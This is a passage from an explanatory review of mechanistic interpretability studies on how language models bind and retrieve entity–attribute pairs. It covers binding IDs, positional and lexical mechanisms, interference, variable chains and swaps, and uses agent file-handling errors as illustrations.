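To test for the intermediate step, Prakash and colleagues used a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so that the right answer was "tea". They then copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the answer. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the vector evidently represented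 "first drink", which was beer in the original story. If it had contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if it had had no effect, the model would still have answered "coffee".

This experiment also deliberately causes a swap error. When the pointer is wrong, every later step still works properly, but the model names a drink that belongs to someone else. An agent could name the wrong file in the same way, even if the text and the stored pairs were correct and the final lookup worked. The study doesn't show how often this happens, because each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. Most of the other models that Prakash and colleagues tried, especially the smaller ones, were too unreliable on these stories to be worth analysing.

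### Several facts about each person

One tag per person is not enough if a text gives several facts about each. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. If Jose, Austin and Berlin all had the same tag, a question about where Jose lives would match both cities. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes a tag with two coordinates. The first represents the person or object and the second represents the relation, so each fact has its own cell in a grid.

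Dai and colleagues studied Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on short stories that gave four facts about each of three people or products. In the middle layers, the vectors at the twelve answers formed a rough grid, with one direction for the person or product and another for the relation. To test whether the models use this grid, they asked questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the model must infer that the relation is the current home. Raising the relation coordinate at "Perm" by one made the correct answer, Berlin, less likely and the next fact about Jose more likely. Disturbing the vectors along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. For the shifts between grid cells, they report changes in the scores of the two answers, which are harder to interpret than Feng and Steinhardt's reversal rates.

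The relation coordinate depends on more than word order. When the stories gave the facts about the second and third person in a different order, the grid kept its general shape, and a decoder trained on these shuffled stories still explained about 80% of the variation in the original stories' coordinates. Relations with similar meanings, such as the jobs a person hated and disliked, also lay close together. If closeness causes confusion here, as it did between Feng and Steinhardt's tags, an agent should mix up the person who approved a payment with the person who authorised it more often than with the person who received it, though Dai and colleagues did not test this.

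They also looked for a common grid across subjects such as cities, jobs and products. A decoder for one subject often failed on another, but worked much better once they shifted the vectors by the average difference between the two subjects. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, which makes the cells' average positions coincide whether or not the model uses a common grid. The improvement alone is therefore weaker evidence than Feng and Steinhardt's transfer of tags between tasks.

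*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) proposes adding an index for the "discourse space" in which a fact holds, separate from the entity and its order.

### One mechanism or several?

These studies largely describe the same process at different points. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes their common finding that models represent the order of items independently of their content and use it to match entities with attributes. Feng and Steinhardt changed the tags where the model reads the pairs, Dai and colleagues (2024) changed them where the question names a box, and Prakash and colleagues changed them at the last token. The arithmetic is also similar. One of the 2024 interventions subtracts the average vector for the first place from the average for another place and adds the result, which is Feng and Steinhardt's Δ restricted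 to the directions that encode order.

The accounts predict different mistakes. Suppose an agent is asked to delete the third of seven files and picks the wrong one. If tags lie along a line in order of mention, it should choose the second or fourth file more often than the seventh. If the tags are interchangeable labels, all six wrong files should be equally likely. Texts with two pairs cannot distinguish these accounts because they allow only one wrong answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also distinguishes a "lexical" route, by which the model finds a box through the identity of the item in the question. Errors on that route would not be expected to favour neighbouring boxes.

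If the grid account is correct, an agent could instead get the person or the relation wrong separately. When looking up Jose's home, it could retrieve Sean's home or Jose's birthplace. Making the names in the text more distinct should reduce the first kind of error, and making the relations more distinct should reduce the second.

The order in which files and contents are mentioned can also conflict with how they are paired, as in "The folder contains files A and B. B holds the draft and A holds the final version." A model that matched the first file mentioned with the first content mentioned would delete A when asked to delete the draft. A model that assigned its tags according to the second sentence would correctly delete B. The shuffled stories show that the relation coordinate can persist when the order changes, but not which file the model would choose here.

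### How training produces the tags

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, by Melody Li and Taylor Webb, investigates why these tags appear without anyone designing them. For the binding task, Li and Webb trained a transformer of about 100 million parameters on lists of two pairs followed by a question, all in arbitrary tokens. The pairings were new each time, so memorising them would not help.

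Their steering test used names that played no part in calculating the tags, yet swapping the tags switched the answer to the other pair's attribute every time. This shows that the same tag works for many names. The model could have seen these names in training, however, so the test doesn't establish whether the tag would work for a word the model had never encountered.

The exchange worked much better when the training data was more varied. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it switched 23% of the answers, while with larger vocabularies it switched all or nearly all of them. Li and Webb also varied how many tokens could appear both as names and as attributes. When every token had a fixed role, the rate fell to 44%. Ordinary text is closer to this condition, since "Alice" is rarely an attribute and "tall" is rarely a name, yet the exchange worked almost perfectly in LLaMA-30b. Something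 else in the training of large models must encourage the tags, perhaps the great variety of the text.

The architecture mattered less, since a plain network without attention also reached 100%. In a related task, continuing patterns such as ABA or ABB with new tokens, some transformers gave nearly perfect answers, but the exchange of roles had almost no effect. They relied on statistics about individual tokens, and with a small vocabulary they failed when Li and Webb reversed the tokens' usual roles. A model can therefore score high on a binding test by using a shortcut that will fail on different data.

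Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, observed such a shortcut while training a transformer of 37.8 million parameters to read 17-line programs and report the value of a variable. Given "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", for example, it should report 8 for z. At first the model only learned to answer with a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains of assignments tend to start near the top. It later learned to follow chains of up to four steps, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

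In the middle phase, many of the wrong answers would have been numbers that belonged to other variables in the same program, so they would have looked like swap errors even though the model was not following the assignments at all. The finished model still used the shortcut. When the answer to a chain of two or more steps was on the first line, the model often moved it straight to the end instead of passing it along the chain.

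### Is this variable binding?

*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) quotes Gary Marcus and colleagues' definition of variable binding as tying a variable, such as X in algebra or the subject of a sentence, to "an arbitrary instantiation of that variable". This definition specifies what a system must do but not how. Classical theorists usually also have a particular method in mind, the addressable memory of an ordinary computer.

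There is a good case that the models meet the definition. Their tags work for arbitrary names, and tags from sentences about fruit also work in sentences about countries. In the drinks experiment, the model represented "first drink" separately from any particular drink, as a variable should. Wu and colleagues conclude that their transformer learned to use the residual stream as an addressable memory.

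Evidence from other tasks supports the same conclusion. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found attention heads in Llama3-70B that convert tokens into abstract variables, others that continue a pattern of variables, and others that convert the result back into a token. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, showed that pairs of fillers and roles, combined as in tensor products, closely approximate the internal vectors of seven language models. Editing one such pair could make a network treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer were the clever one. Their method also predicted the vectors for combinations it had not been fitted to, which is the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. For example, it predicted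 the vector for "scientist" as a subject after being fitted to the word only in other roles.

Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial texts with a few items and single-token names, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that their data are synthetic. The small number of items is only weak evidence against a general ability, because Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves argued that limited memory does not disprove one. Tags that follow the order of mention are not a problem in themselves either, since a computer can also assign addresses in order. A more serious problem is that ordering IDs line up between objects and boxes that the text never relates, whereas a program stores a pointer only when an instruction tells it to.

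The tags are also less exact than addresses, since LLaMA-13b could not keep two pairs apart when their tags were close together. On this evidence, language models bind variables in Marcus's sense, at least in short texts, but only approximately. A model can attach the right tag to the draft and still retrieve the file with the most similar tag instead, an error that a classical program would not make if it had stored the draft's correct address.

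## Recalling one pair from a long list

Most of these experiments used lists of two or three pairs, where the order of mention explains nearly every answer. But an agent may have to work with a folder of twenty files, each with a one-line description. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models cannot reliably use order to find items in the middle of lists that long, and that they compensate by using two other methods.

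### Three routes to the same answer

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and is then asked what Tim loves. It can work out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieve the food or drink from that pair, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the positional mechanism. It can also use the name itself, which they call the lexical mechanism. While reading the text, the model copies a trace of "Tim" onto "tea", and when it reaches the question, it searches for the word that carries this trace.

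The lexical mechanism cannot answer "Who loves tea?" These models attend only from later tokens to earlier ones, so the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes afterwards. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to "Tim". This third mechanism is called "reflexive" because the pointer originates at the word it leads back to. An agent would be in the same situation if its notes contained "report.docx belongs to Ann" and the user asked it to delete Ann's file.

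Gur-Arieh and colleagues confirmed by blocking attention that the two mechanisms get their information from different places. For questions that depend on the reflexive pointer, they stopped the item in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that suit the lexical mechanism, they stopped the item in the question from attending to any of the listed items. Accuracy stayed at 90%, because a lexical search needs only the word in the question.

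### Prompts that make the routes disagree

In an ordinary run, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so correct answers cannot show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from this run into the run about Tim, just before the layer where the answer appears in that vector.

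If the copied vector means "second pair", the model should answer "jam", which is second in the original text. If it means "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the copy has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the second question, so the patch might have copied the word itself. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" with "cod", which appears nowhere in the original text. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer as before, but it did when they patched the next one. The vector from the earlier layer must have contained a pointer, which could not retrieve "cod" from a text that lacked it.

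The main experiment used lists of 20 groups, each with two or three items. Nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, were tested on two tasks, and two of the smaller models were tested on all ten. In every model, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B, the most closely studied model. The lexical mechanism contributed most there when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but were close to the position the positional mechanism predicted.

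Gur-Arieh and colleagues also padded the shorter lists to the length of the longest, and the positional mechanism still weakened mainly with the number of groups. But when they added much more padding (10,000 tokens), Gemma-2-2B had almost no usable positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the very first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too.

### Adding up the signals

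Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each item i in the list a score:

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i | p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. Each bracket is 1 if the item is in that place and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single item. N is a normal curve centred on p, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring items. Its spread, σ, is larger when p is in the middle of the list. The lexical weight can also vary with l, and the reflexive weight with r. The predicted probability that an item is the answer is proportional to e^Y, where Y is the item's score.

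To see what the formula implies, suppose that the right file is tenth in a list of twenty. With an invented positional weight of 30 and a spread of 3, the positional scores are:

right file: 30 × 0.1330 = 3.99

next file: 30 × 0.1258 = 3.77

The difference is about 0.22, so the right file is only e^0.22, or about 1.24, times as likely as the file next to it. Over the whole list, the right file has a probability of 23%, and its two neighbours together have 36%. A model that always chose the highest score would still be right, but a small disturbance could give a neighbour the higher score. If the spread were 1, as it might be near the ends of a list, the right file would be about 110 times as likely as its neighbour.

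The positional signal is too broad to separate adjacent files, so the model depends on the lexical signal to do it. A lexical weight of 3 on the right file makes it about 25 times as likely as a neighbour, up from 1.24 times, and raises its probability to 85%. With a lexical weight of only 1, the right file is 3.4 times as likely as a neighbour. Its probability is then 44%, and the two neighbours together have 26%, so the model would often name the contents or owner of an adjacent file.

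Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this dependence by copying in a vector from a question about a name that did not occur in the original text. The lexical mechanism then had no match, and the model's answers scattered around the position. When they instead made the positional mechanism point to the same answer as the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave that answer.

On one task, the combined formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B's actual ones, where 1 means identical. A formula that put all the probability on the item at position p reached only 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all 20 items as equally likely. Much of the improvement comes from blurring the positional signal, which gives an average of about 0.76 without either of the other mechanisms. Because the formula describes averages over 150 interventions for each combination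 of places, it predicts how often a model will give each answer, not which answer it will give on a particular occasion.

### Order and identity inside the attention heads

Patching the whole vector at the last token shows that it contains several signals but not where they are. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for them in the queries and keys that attention heads compare. It uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and lists of nine objects in nine boxes. Multiplying every number in a query by every number in a key gives a grid, much like Smolensky's tensor product. The method averages these grids for boxes whose place in the list matches that of the object in the question, and subtracts the average for boxes in other places:

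ΔC = E[q kᵀ | same place] − E[q kᵀ | different place]

This difference isolates the part of the comparison that depends on order. To isolate the part that depends on identity, the researchers replaced the object in both the list and the question, for example jam with a pen, and kept its place and its box the same. In heads that picked out the right box at least 30% of the time, order usually took up two or three directions and identity took up nine or ten.

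They then exchanged the order components of the keys at two boxes, which moved some of the attention from the right box to the other one. Exchanging the identity components also moved some, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random components of the same size had a negligible effect. Since a head's match score is a sum, they could also calculate how much each signal added to it. In one example, the order signal wrongly favoured one box and the identity signal another. If an agent chose the wrong file, this calculation could show whether that file was too close to the right one in the list or too similar in name, though part of each score remained unexplained.

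*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the blurred order signal. Zhou gave models lists of facts, such as who eats what, and measured how the vector at the last token changed when the question switched from one fact to another. Zhou then used the average change as a steering vector on new lists with different names, contents and relations. This made the models answer with the intended fact, out of four, in 84% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did.

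The models counted facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but appears in the second fact. The vectors for questions about such sentences were closer to the average for the second fact in 96% to 99% of cases.

Each place in the order thus has its own address in the space of possible vectors. The first fact is the easiest to reach, and the addresses of later facts are closer together. Zhou derives that if random noise of standard deviation σ displaces the vector, and the nearest other address is at distance d, the chance of reaching the wrong fact is at least the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds d/(2σ). This lower bound is about 2% when d is 4σ and about 16% when d is 2σ.

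How much a model relies on order also depends on its design. The models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied encode position in every layer. Many newer models treat position differently from layer to layer, or leave it out of some layers. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same kind of patching to 22 models. The positional mechanism had the largest share of the three in all 13 models that encode position uniformly, up to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. In all nine newer designs, the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share, and the positional share was as low as 22%.

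These models also differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three models of 665 million parameters trained in the same way. Removing position encoding from the layers that attend to the whole text roughly halved the ratio of retrieval by position to retrieval by other means. The changed model was better at retrieving several targets from a long text, but worse at telling a target from similar items. An agent built on such a model might confuse neighbouring files less often and files with similar names more often.

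### How many pairs a model can recall

These experiments explain how a model finds an item, but they don't measure how often it fails without any intervention. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures this by giving models lists that assign a one-word task to each of several entities, then asking for one entity's task. It defines a model's capacity as the number of pairs at which recall accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance.

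The tests covered twelve models of up to 3 billion parameters and lists of up to 64 pairs. Capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.82, so doubling a model's size increased the number of pairs it could handle by a factor of about 1.8. This estimate is rough because it rests on eleven models from four families, and the confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.67 to 1.25.

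A coarser test of 30 models of up to 12 billion parameters suggests that size is less decisive. In the Pythia family, recall fell past the halfway point at 3 to 6 pairs in every model from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen2.5 family, the number of pairs at which this happened rose from 3 at 0.5 billion parameters to 24 at 3 billion, the most the test could register, but was only 16 at 7 billion. The median was 3 pairs for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for models trained with newer ones. However, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no effect of training method among the models of up to 3 billion parameters once they accounted for size. Only three of those models used newer methods, so this comparison is limited.

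The halfway point is far too lenient for an agent that deletes files. Even high accuracy on single questions may not be enough if a job requires several lookups. If each of ten lookups is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% when errors are independent, and can range from 50% to 95% depending on how often errors coincide.

Adding 256 tokens of irrelevant text between the list and the question lowered accuracy on a single pair by a median of 14 percentage points. On lists of eight pairs, eight models scored between 27% and 96% without this filler, and all fell to between 10% and 31% with it. Models with a high capacity were not reliably less affected by the filler.

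Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that a recall curve cannot show whether a model failed to store a pair or failed to retrieve it. A model that stores 80% of the pairs and retrieves all of those would score the same as one that stores every pair but retrieves only 80% of them. They also found that an item's position in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, while the overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. But the wrong answers came from neighbouring items no more often than chance.

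This finding counts against a simple reading of the worked example, in which a blurred position should produce mostly neighbours' answers. The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw clustering around a position after forcing the mechanisms to disagree, whereas Ravulapalli and Chadha counted ordinary errors, with 256 tokens of filler before the question. Their test also compared position with overlap and left out the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. For now, the clustering is well established under patching, but it is not reliable for diagnosing an agent's mistakes from its log.

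### Old values that return

A list can also mention the same thing repeatedly, as when a log records each new status of a file. In psychology, proactive interference occurs when older information disrupts the recall of newer information, and retroactive interference is the reverse. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested proactive interference with 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "landform", each given 3 to 400 values in turn. The updates to different labels were interleaved, and the model had to report the latest value of each.

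Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, in models ranging from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. With few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from shortly before the latest one. With more updates, the wrong values came from further back, and at the highest update counts the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared or gave no value.

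To separate the effect of interference from that of text length, Wang and Sun held the length fixed and varied only how many of the 46 labels the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two labels and less than 5% of the time with all 46. Length alone therefore does not cause the decline, although the model also had to report 46 values instead of two. Researchers disagree about whether such losses come from competition between stored items or from imprecise attention.

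Telling models to forget a label's earlier values helped little, and errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting into the text a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values and the assistant answers worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. Step-by-step reasoning brought no general improvement.

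*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used similar sequences but asked for either the first or the latest value, to compare the two kinds of interference on the same text. Across 39 models, average accuracy on first values was 94% when each label had three values, 73% when it had 100 and 25% when it had 300. On latest values, accuracy fell from 94% to 3%. Every model scored better overall on first values, whereas people in comparable experiments usually find older information harder to recall.

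Larger models were better at recalling first values, with size accounting for about half of the variation between models. For latest values, size accounted for only 6%, which could be due to chance. Wang and Sun had found, in a smaller set of open models, that size does help with latest values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that the difference arises partly because their own set contains more models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They also had to estimate the sizes of the proprietary models. Reasoning models did well on first values, but o1, which tied for the best overall score on them, came 35th on latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost equally good at both. Some individual results are odd, such as a small Llama model that recalled 0% of first values at the lowest load and 76% at the highest, so the averages deserve more weight. The newest models in the comparison,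 GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 family, are no longer current.

When the models failed to give a label's latest value, 56% of their errors were other values of the same label and 42% were answers with no value. When they failed to give the first value, the proportions were 46% and 51%. For both questions, less than 1% of errors were invented values, in contrast to what Wang and Sun saw at high loads, and less than 1% were values of other labels.

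All the values in this test were real examples of their category, so a model asked about visual art could reject "harpsichord" without remembering any pairing. The test therefore measures whether a model knows which of a label's values is current. It gives swaps between labels little chance to appear, so that last figure does not show that models rarely make them. In an agent's records, the values often don't show which label they belong to. If several customers have changed their addresses, the agent could use an old address of the right customer or the current address of the wrong one, and neither mistake would be apparent from the address itself.

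## Sentences that interleave two facts, and facts that change

In most of the lists so far, each pair had its own clause, and no later sentence changed the pair. In ordinary text, one sentence can state facts about two people at once, a name can stand for another name, and a file can move after the model has read its location.

### Two people at one token

In *Slot Machines*, Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey studied whether a single token can carry facts about more than one person. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with four sentences per character. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as brave or patient. They ran the prompts through Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and recorded the vector at the end of every sentence.

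An ordinary probe looks for a trait in the same form everywhere. But the model might represent "tall" in one way while it reads about the tall person and in another way while it reads about the next person. The multi-slot probe allows for this by training several linear classifiers, called slots, at the same time. For each character, a small router decides how much weight each slot gets at a given token. If h is the vector at that token, the probe's prediction for character e is

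p(e) = softmax(Σ α_k(e, h) · W_k h), summed over the slots k

Here W_k h contains slot k's score for each trait, α_k(e, h) is the router's weight for that slot, and softmax converts the total scores into probabilities. The training does not specify what each slot should specialise in.

With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of the traits, averaged over all characters and positions. It identified 47.0% with two slots and 56.3% with four, compared with about 7% for guessing. One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The weights of these two slots were almost uncorrelated, so the model represents "this person is tall" and "the previous person is tall" in different directions. The probe was almost always right about the current character and usually right about the previous one, but much less accurate about earlier ones, except for the first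 in the list.

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested how the model uses each slot, with lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." When they asked who came after Alice, patching the trace of Alice at Bob's tokens changed the answer. Steering that trace so that Alice's trait became the opposite of Bob's made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbours. But when they asked whether anyone was tall, or what the tall character was called, patching the trace at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, whereas patching Alice's own tokens affected the answer. The model therefore uses the prior-entity slot to compare neighbours but not to look up individual facts, even though a probe can read those facts there.

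### Two facts that share a word

This limit should cause trouble when the same word completes two facts. Bogdan and Lindsey used texts such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." The correct answer to "What does Bob prepare?" is "drinks."

The model processes text from left to right, so at "Alice prepares" it has not yet reached what she prepares. It can complete that fact at "food" at the earliest, and it has to complete "Bob consumes food" there too. If it only added traces of the earlier words to "food", that token would carry Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming. The token "drinks" would carry the same four traces, and they would not show who prepares which. Fodor and Pylyshyn described this problem for a network representing that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally.

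In each of the test's 400 prompts, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with one of the two objects, so chance accuracy was 50%. One control gave every fact its own sentence. Another put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model complete each fact at a different name.

Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the interleaved sentences. Much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made frequent mistakes, as did older commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, so the words and the question did not cause the mistakes. Even a score of 75% would not show that a model can do the task, because a model that stored only one of the two facts at each object would answer half the questions correctly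 and could get half of the rest right by guessing.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine the internals of these models but suggest three possible explanations. The models may compress "Alice prepares" into a single vector, keep each fact in its own slot at "food", or put one fact on "food" and the other on the punctuation after it.

This result limits what we can learn about frontier models from small ones. An error that is common in every open model tested may be rare in a newer commercial one, and the newer model may avoid it through a mechanism that nobody has traced. Frontier models could still use binding IDs for simple sentences, since success on hard ones doesn't rule that out. The behavioural test is easier to apply to frontier models than the explanation is, because the test needs only a model's answers.

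The test also required an immediate answer. A model that reasons in writing first could rewrite the sentence as two, giving each fact its own token, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not test this. An agent might need to split up the sentences in an email that says "Ann approved, and Ben rejected, the March invoice. Ben approved, and Ann rejected, the April one." If it was told to pay the invoice Ann approved and mixed up these facts, it would pay the April one.

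### Variables that point to other variables

In computer programs, a name often stands for another name. Wu and colleagues trained their small transformer on such programs, in which a chain of names led from the queried letter to its digit. The programs also contained distracting chains, some of which branched off the correct one.

The model learned to answer with a digit in about 800 training steps, and relied on the first two lines from about step 1,200 to step 14,000. During that time it was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line, and about 65% of the time when it was on the second. It learned to follow chains in general between steps 34,000 and 105,400.

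Here is a shortened program of the same kind, with a query for z:

k = 2; m = 5; b = 8; q = b; z = q

A model that relied on the first line would answer 2 instead of 8. The trained model mostly passed the digit forwards while it read the program, rather than waiting for the query and then working backwards. The 8 moved from the third line to the "b" on the right of the fourth, then to the "q" on the right of the fifth, and finally to the query.

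Wu and colleagues traced this route by patching in vectors from a run with a different digit in place of the 8. The model has 12 layers, numbered from 0. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 carried out the first step, heads in layers 7 to 9 carried out the next two, and three heads in the last layer moved the digit to the output. One head in layer 8 took part in the second and third steps, which suggests that the model represents the digit similarly at each point in the chain. The account is incomplete for four-step chains, where patching traced the digit only partway even though the model still answered correctly.

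The model also represented names and values separately. Exchanging only the ten directions that encoded digits changed the output as predicted 92% of the time, and exchanging only the 26 that encoded letters did so 87% of the time. A classical program separates an address from its content in the same way.

Models trained on ordinary text do much worse at this. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested 13 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on programs with three chains, comparing each model's scores for the three possible values. The longest chain that a model could follow with at least 80% accuracy, counting the line with the value itself, ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines, with a median of 2.2 (the fractions come from interpolating between lengths). Qwen3-8B was right 83.5% of the time with three lines, 54% with four and 41.5% with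 five, where chance is 33%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 292 billion parameters, reached only 4.0 lines.

Extra layers did not help much. OLMo models with 32 and 64 layers both reached about 2.6 lines. Using probes, Jin and colleagues found that each line inherits information about its chain from the line it refers to. In Qwen3-8B, this process stopped at the fourth line, although many layers remained.

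They then added a small trainable adjustment, called a LoRA, at one layer of Qwen3-8B and left the original weights unchanged. The LoRA had 65,537 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model. Training it on chains of up to 20 lines raised the model's accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. These programs had two chains, and an answer counted as correct only if the right value scored highest in the whole vocabulary. After training, existing attention heads attended further up the chain. Blocking each line's attention to the line it referred to brought accuracy back to about chance.

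The model therefore already had most of the machinery it needed but did not normally use it on long chains. The adjustment had to come early enough for the middle layers to act on it. Training the adjustment at layer 21 instead of layer 20 reduced the longest reliable chain from 20.5 lines to 5.2.

An agent meets such chains when "latest" points to "version 3", which points to a particular contract. Two or three links may be manageable without written reasoning, but these results suggest that a small model could easily make a mistake in a longer chain. The error could look like a swap between files, even if the model had read each link correctly.

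### When two boxes swap contents

In all these programs, a variable keeps its value once it has one. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studies texts in which a pairing changes. For example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R, the model has to say what Box R contains.

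A model could rewrite its record as soon as it reads the swap, putting the sock with Box R and the rabbit with Box S. Alternatively, it could leave the original binding IDs in place and apply the swap only when it needs an answer. With IDs 0, 1 and 2 for the three original pairs, the swap is then a rule for converting one ID into another:

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

To answer the question, the model starts with Box R's original ID, 0, and converts it to 1. It then retrieves the object that has had ID 1 from the beginning, the sock.

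Oh and Demberg found evidence for the second method in Gemma models with 9 and 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the text. If the model had rewritten its record, this information should have passed through an updated representation of Box R. Copying in the vector from another run at the end of the swap sentence also had only a limited effect, mainly on the answer about one box. Doing the same at the point of the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about.

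A small share of the model's attention heads was enough for most of its accuracy. With only 38 of its 672 heads functioning normally, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma still chose the right object 89% of the time. The full model was right every time, and random sets of 38 heads gave 34%, about chance. In the larger Gemma, 83 heads were enough for 91% accuracy. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 40 heads gave 84%, compared with 99% for the full model. The full version of the smallest Llama was right only 71% of the time, and 42 heads were enough to match that.

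Oh and Demberg tested whether some of these heads act as a pointer by copying only their attention weights from a run on a second text into the original run. In the main test, the second text listed Box S first and Box R second, so after the swap Box R contained the first object in that text. If the weights encode a place in the text, they should direct the model to the first object in the original text, the rabbit. In a control test, the second text differed from the original only in its objects, so its answer was an egg. If the weights transferred the object itself, the egg's score should rise. In the group of heads with the strongest effect, the rabbit's score rose by 6.79 in the main test, while the egg's rose by only 0.26 in the control.

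The rabbit is also what Box R contained before the swap, so this kind of pointer error produces the same answer as ignoring the swap. Similarly, if an agent opened a file's old location after a move, that action alone could not show whether the agent had failed to register the move or had registered it and then looked in the wrong place.

The details differed between models. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, changing the ID in the heads' queries changed which ID the heads attended to most in 47% of cases, and changing it in the keys did so in 31%. The two changes largely cancelled out when made together, as they did when Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags of both names and countries. The effects were much weaker in the larger Gemma. In the Llama models, changing the keys had most of the effect, and changing the queries as well did not cancel it.

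### Does a model keep a running record?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences with seven boxes and three kinds of change: putting a new object into a box, removing one, and moving one between boxes. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B and repeated parts of the analysis with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B.

By the end of the text, the model that Tang and colleagues tested had collected the contents of the box named in the question, but not the locations of objects across all seven boxes. If a model keeps a running record, its internal vectors should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained one set of probes to decode each object's location from the last token, and another to decode only whether an object was in the box named in the question. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set stayed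 below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%), while the second reached nearly 90% (chance was 50%).

The probes did not find that earlier states of that box were easiest to decode in earlier layers, as would be expected if the model applied the changes one at a time as information passed through its layers. The sentences describing the changes did not contain the updated contents of the boxes either. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant sentences in parallel after identifying which box the question is about.

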